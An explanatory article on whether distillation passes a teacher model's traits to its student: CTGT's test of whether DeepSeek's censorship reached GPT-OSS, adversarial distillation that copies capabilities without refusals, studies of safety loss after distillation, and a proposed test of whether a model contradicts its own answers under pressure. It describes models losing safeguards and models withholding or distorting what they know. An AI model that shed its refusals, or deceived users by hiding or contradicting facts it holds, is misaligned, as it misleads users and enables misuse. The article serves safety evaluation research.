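DeepSeek's models avoid or distort some political questions about China, so they are convenient for testing whether a student inherits an unwanted disposition from its teacher. In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models, reported such an experiment. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described it in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the student was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters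 and so is not a small model.

The training covered only finance. When the student made a mistake on a problem, DeepSeek wrote a short hint at that point. The student continued from the hint, and the loss covered roughly the next 100 tokens. In a second version, the student wrote its own hints.

To test for selective answers, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, one about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four language models scored how far each answer avoided or distorted the facts, from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human ones. The difference within each pair separates avoidance of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Penligent gives these averages:

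| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Trained with its own hints | 15.5 | 15.2 | 0.3 |
| Trained with DeepSeek's hints | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The DeepSeek-taught student did not move towards its teacher. Gorlla wrote that every student stayed within one point of its base, but Penligent's figures put this one 1.8 points from its base. That shift is small and away from the teacher.

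This was a lenient test because the student and teacher had different origins, DeepSeek supplied only hints, and the 220 training prompts contained nothing politically sensitive about China. The student that wrote its own hints also did nearly as well on finance as the one that used DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek may have taught that student very little. CTGT has a commercial interest in distillation, though it released its test questions and code for others to check. It plans to repeat the experiment with a Chinese student model such as Qwen. A Qwen model would still not share DeepSeek's weights, so a stronger test would use a student derived from the same DeepSeek base.

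Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* overstates the result, because the student began as an American model that answered the censored questions normally and had no censorship to undo. Semafor does report that the study covered only one pair of models and did not test safety refusals.

### Copied models and lost safeguards

Developers also worry that others will use distillation to copy their models without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation and describes how one model can learn another's knowledge and capabilities from its outputs. If the copy gains those capabilities without the original's refusals, more people can misuse them. Penligent argues that distillation in general can transfer capabilities without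 refusals, because a training set of successful, harmless answers doesn't show what the teacher would have refused.

Independent tests partly support this. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, concluded that distillation and other late training "may lead to a systematic degradation of safety alignment". But the three safest models it tested were all reasoning models. *aiXamine* (2026) found that the effect depends on the method. For Qwen2.5-14B, distillation from R1 sharply reduced resistance to adversarial inputs, while IDA, a method used by the developer Cogito, improved it.

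*aiXamine* also compared each student's internal activations with its base model's on 50 altered sentences from a standard language test. The R1 student's activations were almost unrelated to its base model's, while the IDA student's stayed close. The activations were taken from the last position of the input, just before the response begins. A student that has learned to begin its responses with reasoning would probably differ there even if it understood the sentence equally well, so the difference is weak evidence about why robustness fell.

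These results concern safety that the student's starting model already had. A copy of a closed model can't lose safeguards it never received, and how dangerous it is depends on the starting model, the text its maker collected and any later safety training. The o1-mini experiment is the closest test of copying a closed model, but its students learned from refusals, which someone copying a model for its abilities would have little reason to collect.

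### Honesty under pressure

A student's refusal rate is weak evidence of whether it will tell the truth when a user wants to hear something else. A direct test would be to ask the student a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. The tester would then ask again under pressure, for example by telling the student to defend a company's false claim, and check whether it contradicts that answer.

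A test of honesty has to separate it from knowledge, so it should measure contradictions as a share of the questions a model answers consistently. Suppose a teacher answers 90 of 100 questions consistently and contradicts 27 of those answers under pressure, a rate of 30%. Its student answers only 60 consistently and contradicts 24, a rate of 40%. The student is less honest, even though it contradicts fewer answers in total.

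None of the studies described here runs such a test, or measures flattery, on a teacher, its student and the student's starting model. A related paper, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge*, reports honesty scores below 30% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and two other Chinese models on questions they tend to censor. Simple changes to the prompt made the models considerably more truthful, so they evidently have knowledge that they don't state by default. Running the same questions on R1-0528's Qwen3-8B student and on that student's base model would be a first step that takes little compute.
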